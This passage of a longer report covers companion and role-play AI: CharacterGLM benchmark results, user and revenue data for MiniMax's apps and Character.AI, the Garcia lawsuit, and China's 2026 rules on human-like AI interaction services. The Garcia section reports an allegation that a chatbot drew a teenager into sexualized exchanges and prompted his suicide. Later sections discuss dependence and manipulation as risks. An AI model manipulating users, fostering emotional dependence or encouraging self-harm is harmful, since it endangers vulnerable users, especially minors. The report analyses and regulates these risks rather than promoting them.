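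CharacterJudge's weakness in judging human-likeness matters because the tests disagree most on that quality. CharacterGLM scored 2.87 for it on CharacterBench, below GPT-3.5's 3.32. The 2023 annotators had rated CharacterGLM more than a point above GPT-3.5, and CharacterEval gave it a similar advantage. The tests may have used different sizes and versions of the models, but CharacterJudge's least reliable scores are a poor reason to reject two results that agree. The finding that CharacterGLM had no advantage in consistency is firmer, since it fits all three tests.

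CharacterEval's ranking of models agreed poorly with human rankings in one comparison. *CharacterBench* had ten annotators talk to ten models and rank them, then compared each benchmark's ranking with theirs. CharacterEval's rank correlation with the annotators was 0.21, barely above the zero expected from an unrelated order, while CharacterBench's was 0.73. The comparison is rough because it comes from a competitor and covers only ten models, but it is still a reason not to read much into CharacterGLM's exact place in CharacterEval's ranking.

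The researchers also used the benchmark data to improve the open model, CharacterGLM-6B. They had it write several replies to each prompt, scored the replies with CharacterJudge, and trained the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely. Human annotators who compared the two versions preferred the new one in 42.2 percent of turns and the original in 34.3 percent. Fine-tuning the model on the best-rated examples had not improved it. Some of the 6B model's weakness therefore came from its training, not only its size.

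Other researchers have kept using CharacterBench, including for models that reason before they reply, as in *Thinking in Character* (2025) and *Character-R1* (2026). CharacterBench tests one reply at a time, in an existing conversation. *CPO* (2025) adds a test closer to actual use, with 50 role-play conversations of 15 turns for each pair of models. Those conversations are shorter than the ones in CharacterGLM's first tests, and far shorter than a regular user's relationship with a companion. *RAIDEN Benchmark*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, assesses different abilities at different stages of a conversation, using more than 40,000 utterances and 135 characters.

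Zhipu's later CharGLM-4 is missing from the CharacterBench results and from both later tables of CharacterEval scores, so its ability to stay in character is unknown. The older model's scores are a poor guide to it.

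## Users, rivals and the rules for companion products

Searches in Chinese found no count of registrations, active users, conversations or downloads for AI Utopia or AiU, though Lingxin may have published one. Zhipu's reported figure of 25 million users is for its general assistant, so it does not measure the popularity of Lingxin's characters.

The evidence that businesses used the technology is better. In August 2023 Zheng named two companies working with Lingxin, besides the video app with the group chat of six drama characters. One was iHuman (洪恩), a children's education company. In its question-and-answer product, characters with their own personalities talk to children and teach them. The head of iHuman's AI products said the product went live in the first quarter of 2023, months before Lingxin released CharacterGLM, so it probably started on an earlier model or a prerelease version.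 The other company was Shuzi Xusheng (数字栩生), which makes "digital humans", animated figures that talk to people on a screen. It combined CharacterGLM with its own interaction system to make the figures more emotionally responsive.

Zheng gives no user numbers or contract values for any of the three partners. But they could offer Lingxin an existing audience, which it lacked, and CharacterGLM may well have reached more people through them than through AiU.

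### Rivals with millions of users

MiniMax has disclosed far more, including a breakdown of users and revenue by product in its draft prospectus. Its role-play model nearly tied with CharacterGLM in the 2023 tests, and it built two consumer apps around role-play characters. MiniMax says it launched Talkie, for users abroad, in June 2023 and Xingye (星野), for users in China, that September. The company listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Zhipu.

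MiniMax reported that Talkie and Xingye together averaged 20.05 million monthly active users in the first nine months of 2025, up from 14.7 million in 2024 and 2.9 million in 2023. These figures count devices and accounts, so one person can appear more than once.

Many people who try the apps do not stay. By the end of September 2025, the two apps had 147.1 million cumulative users, about seven times their monthly active users. They gained about 5.7 million new users a month in 2025, down from 7.1 million in 2024. If each newcomer counts as active in the first month, the average number of returning users nearly doubled, from about 7.6 million in 2024 to 14.4 million in 2025. Returning users matter most for dependence, because only people who keep coming back can form a long attachment.

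The two apps earned $18.75 million in those nine months, or about 10 cents per active user per month. Advertising brought in 60 percent, subscriptions 35 percent and in-app purchases 5 percent. About 1.39 million users paid at least once, equal to less than 7 percent of the average number of monthly active users. MiniMax earns advertising revenue when users view or click ads, so it has a financial reason to keep people in the apps.

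Running such a service is also expensive. MiniMax's gross margin on its consumer products was only 4.7 percent in the same period, mostly because of the cost of computing the replies. In 2023, the year both apps launched, it spent $22.0 million promoting them, while they brought in less than $0.8 million. That spending was more than twice what Zhipu paid for the whole of Lingxin, so Lingxin would have struggled to match it in competing for users.

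Companion apps have since become a smaller part of MiniMax's business. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts total revenue for the year at $79 million, with more than 70 percent from outside China. The company's 236 million cumulative users include people who used any of its consumer products, including a video generator, so the number using AI companions is unclear. Revenue from all consumer products doubled to $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). But consumer products fell from about 70 to 37 percent of total revenue because sales to developers and businesses grew much faster.

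The American service Character.AI is similar in size. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that it had more than 20 million monthly active users in January 2026. The table compares it with Lingxin's and MiniMax's products.

| | AI Utopia and AiU | Character.AI | Talkie and Xingye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the characters | Users | Users can make their own | Users can make their own |
| Model | An earlier Lingxin model on AI Utopia, CharacterGLM on AiU | Its own, as of 2023 | MiniMax's own |
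| Is the model open? | Only the smallest CharacterGLM, for research | No, as of 2023 | Some MiniMax models are, but it does not specify which one plays the characters |
| Revenue | No figure found | No figure found | $18.75 million in nine months of 2025, mostly from advertising |
| Monthly users | No figure found | More than 20 million (January 2026) | 20.05 million on average (January to September 2025) |
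| Protection of minors | No specific measures reported at AiU's 2023 testing stage | A ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, announced in 2025 | Chinese rules cover Xingye from July 2026, but not Talkie abroad |

### Dependence and the Garcia case

The main worry about companion products is that users will become emotionally dependent on a character and withdraw from other people. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts trace this attachment to basic design features of chatbots: their human-like manner, ability to hold long conversations and tendency to remember personal information. Lingxin advertised all three when it launched CharacterGLM. Removing the memory or human-like manner to reduce dependence would also make the character a worse companion.

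Teenagers may be at particular risk. Experts told Fortune that teenagers may struggle to understand a chatbot's limits, and that mental health problems and isolation among young people have risen sharply. By July 2025 nearly three in four American teenagers had used an AI companion. That September the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions.

The best-known legal case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, alleging that one of its chatbots had drawn him into sexualized exchanges and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit alleging teen's death was linked to chatbot*. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start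 the company and later returned. Google had previously said it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

All the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Because of the settlement, no trial tested the claim that the chatbot caused Setzer's death. He had already been struggling with his mental health, which would have made that claim harder to prove but is also a reason for a company to take more care with such a user.

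In 2025, before it settled, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters and develop a different experience for them. This goes further than filtering harmful messages because it removes the long, free conversations in which an attachment can form. Enforcing the ban depends on the company knowing how old its users are.

The case for companionship is strongest for people who have few others to talk to. An old person can talk to a character at any hour and repeat stories without trying anyone's patience, and for someone isolated the alternative may be no conversation at all. Chinese regulators accept part of this argument. CGTN (2026) reported that an official acknowledged AI's benefits in education and elderly care while announcing new restrictions, and the restrictions encourage companionship for the elderly. The legal scholars 董 and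 汪 (2026) also write in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that such services meet a human need for emotional company.

These are judgments about what companions can be good for, not measurements of whether users become less lonely. MiniMax's growing number of returning users doesn't show that either, because a monthly count doesn't distinguish people who enjoy an app from people who cannot stop using it. The evidence of harm is also limited. 辛, 沈 and colleagues (2026), in *我们还是理性人吗*, describe dependence and manipulation as increasingly prominent risks and point to American cases that include Garcia's, but a handful of lawsuits can't show how often companions do harm. The cases are enough to justify precautions for minors, for whom the possible harm is grave and the benefit less clear, but they are a weaker argument for keeping adults away from such products.

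### China's 2026 measures

China has regulated these services directly since 15 July 2026, when interim measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies had issued the measures on 10 April. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation of the 32 articles, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

Article 2 of the measures covers AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. This includes care, companionship and support through text, images, sound or video. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are not covered as long as they do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so calling a companion an assistant does not exempt it.

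Article 8 forbids providers from excessively pleasing users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce addiction. These bans are broad, and a regulator would have to decide when friendliness becomes excessive.

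The more practical duties are easier to check. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them of this prominently if they show signs of overdependence, and give them a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation. Xinhua (2026) described the rules as requiring platforms to limit excessive use, but the text sets no maximum number of hours for adults.

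Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotional swings, the service must respond with calming messages and encourage the person to seek help. If there is a clear threat to the user's life or health, such as self-harm, or the user faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires providers to collect the user's age and a contact at registration so that they can reach someone.

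The central rule for minors is a ban on virtual relatives, romantic partners and other intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like interaction. Providers must offer a minors' mode with time limits and reminders of reality. They must also let guardians receive risk alerts, view a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers must identify underage users while protecting their privacy, but the measures do not prescribe a method.

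This approach is narrower than Character.AI's. A 17-year-old in China may still have long conversations with a fictional detective, which Character.AI's policy would prevent. But the Chinese rules bind every provider in the market, while Character.AI's policy covers only its own service.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, authorities can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a serious violation or a refusal to correct one, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. Talkie and Xingye together earned that much in less than half a day in 2025. Authorities can also suspend new registrations or shut the service down, which is a stronger threat. App stores must check whether apps have completed their safety assessments and filings, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

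董 and 汪 criticize the measures for imprecise definitions and for using too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people. They want regulators to consider a user's mental state, and not only membership in a group such as minors, when deciding who gets special protection. That would help lonely or depressed adults, whom the measures otherwise protect mainly through the general rules on dependence and crises. But companies would have to make more judgments about their users' mental health, based on conversations that many users regard as private.

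### What AiU would have to do

AiU would almost certainly fall under the measures if it were open to the public in China now. Its characters were meant to remember users, respond to their moods and develop with them, which closely matches the definition in Article 2.

The operator would have to do a safety assessment at launch and submit it to the provincial internet regulator, regardless of the service's size. Article 22 also requires an assessment when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. At registration, AiU would have to ask for the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact.

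Letting users write their own characters makes the rules on minors harder to apply. Shen Bo, the invented ferry captain, would be a forbidden virtual relative if a 17-year-old user played his niece Xiaomei, but would probably be allowed without the family tie. AiU would have to check the relationship in each profile and keep checking during the chat, because a character who starts as a teacher can become a boyfriend. An operator would have to restrict CharacterGLM's "virtual love" characters to adults.

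Role-play also makes crises harder to detect, because a user who writes about wanting to die may be speaking for a character or describing real intentions. If the system treats every such line as real, it could alarm families over fiction, but if it assumes that everything is part of the story, it will miss the people Article 13 is meant to protect. In a real crisis, helping the user must come before keeping the character consistent, so a model playing a gruff captain must stop being gruff.

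The measures would also affect how the model is trained on conversations that users have corrected. Unless another law provides otherwise, Article 16 now requires providers to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' interactions. People tell companions about their health, family and love lives, so much of the most useful material could need that consent. Users must also be able to copy and delete their chat records, and AiU would probably have to delete any facts its memory database had extracted from those records. Article 11 requires a safety assessment of synthetic training data, which would cover the GPT-4 dialogues the developers used.

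Responsibility is less clear for products run by Lingxin's business customers. iHuman's question-and-answer product might qualify as education, but the measures would cover it if its character built a continuing emotional relationship with a child. The company running the app would then have to obtain parental consent and provide the minors' mode. Zhipu's duties as the model's supplier are harder to determine, since it may not know the child's age or see the whole conversation. 董 and 汪 propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That distinction would matter for Zhipu, which later sold CharGLM-4 to developers of companion apps.
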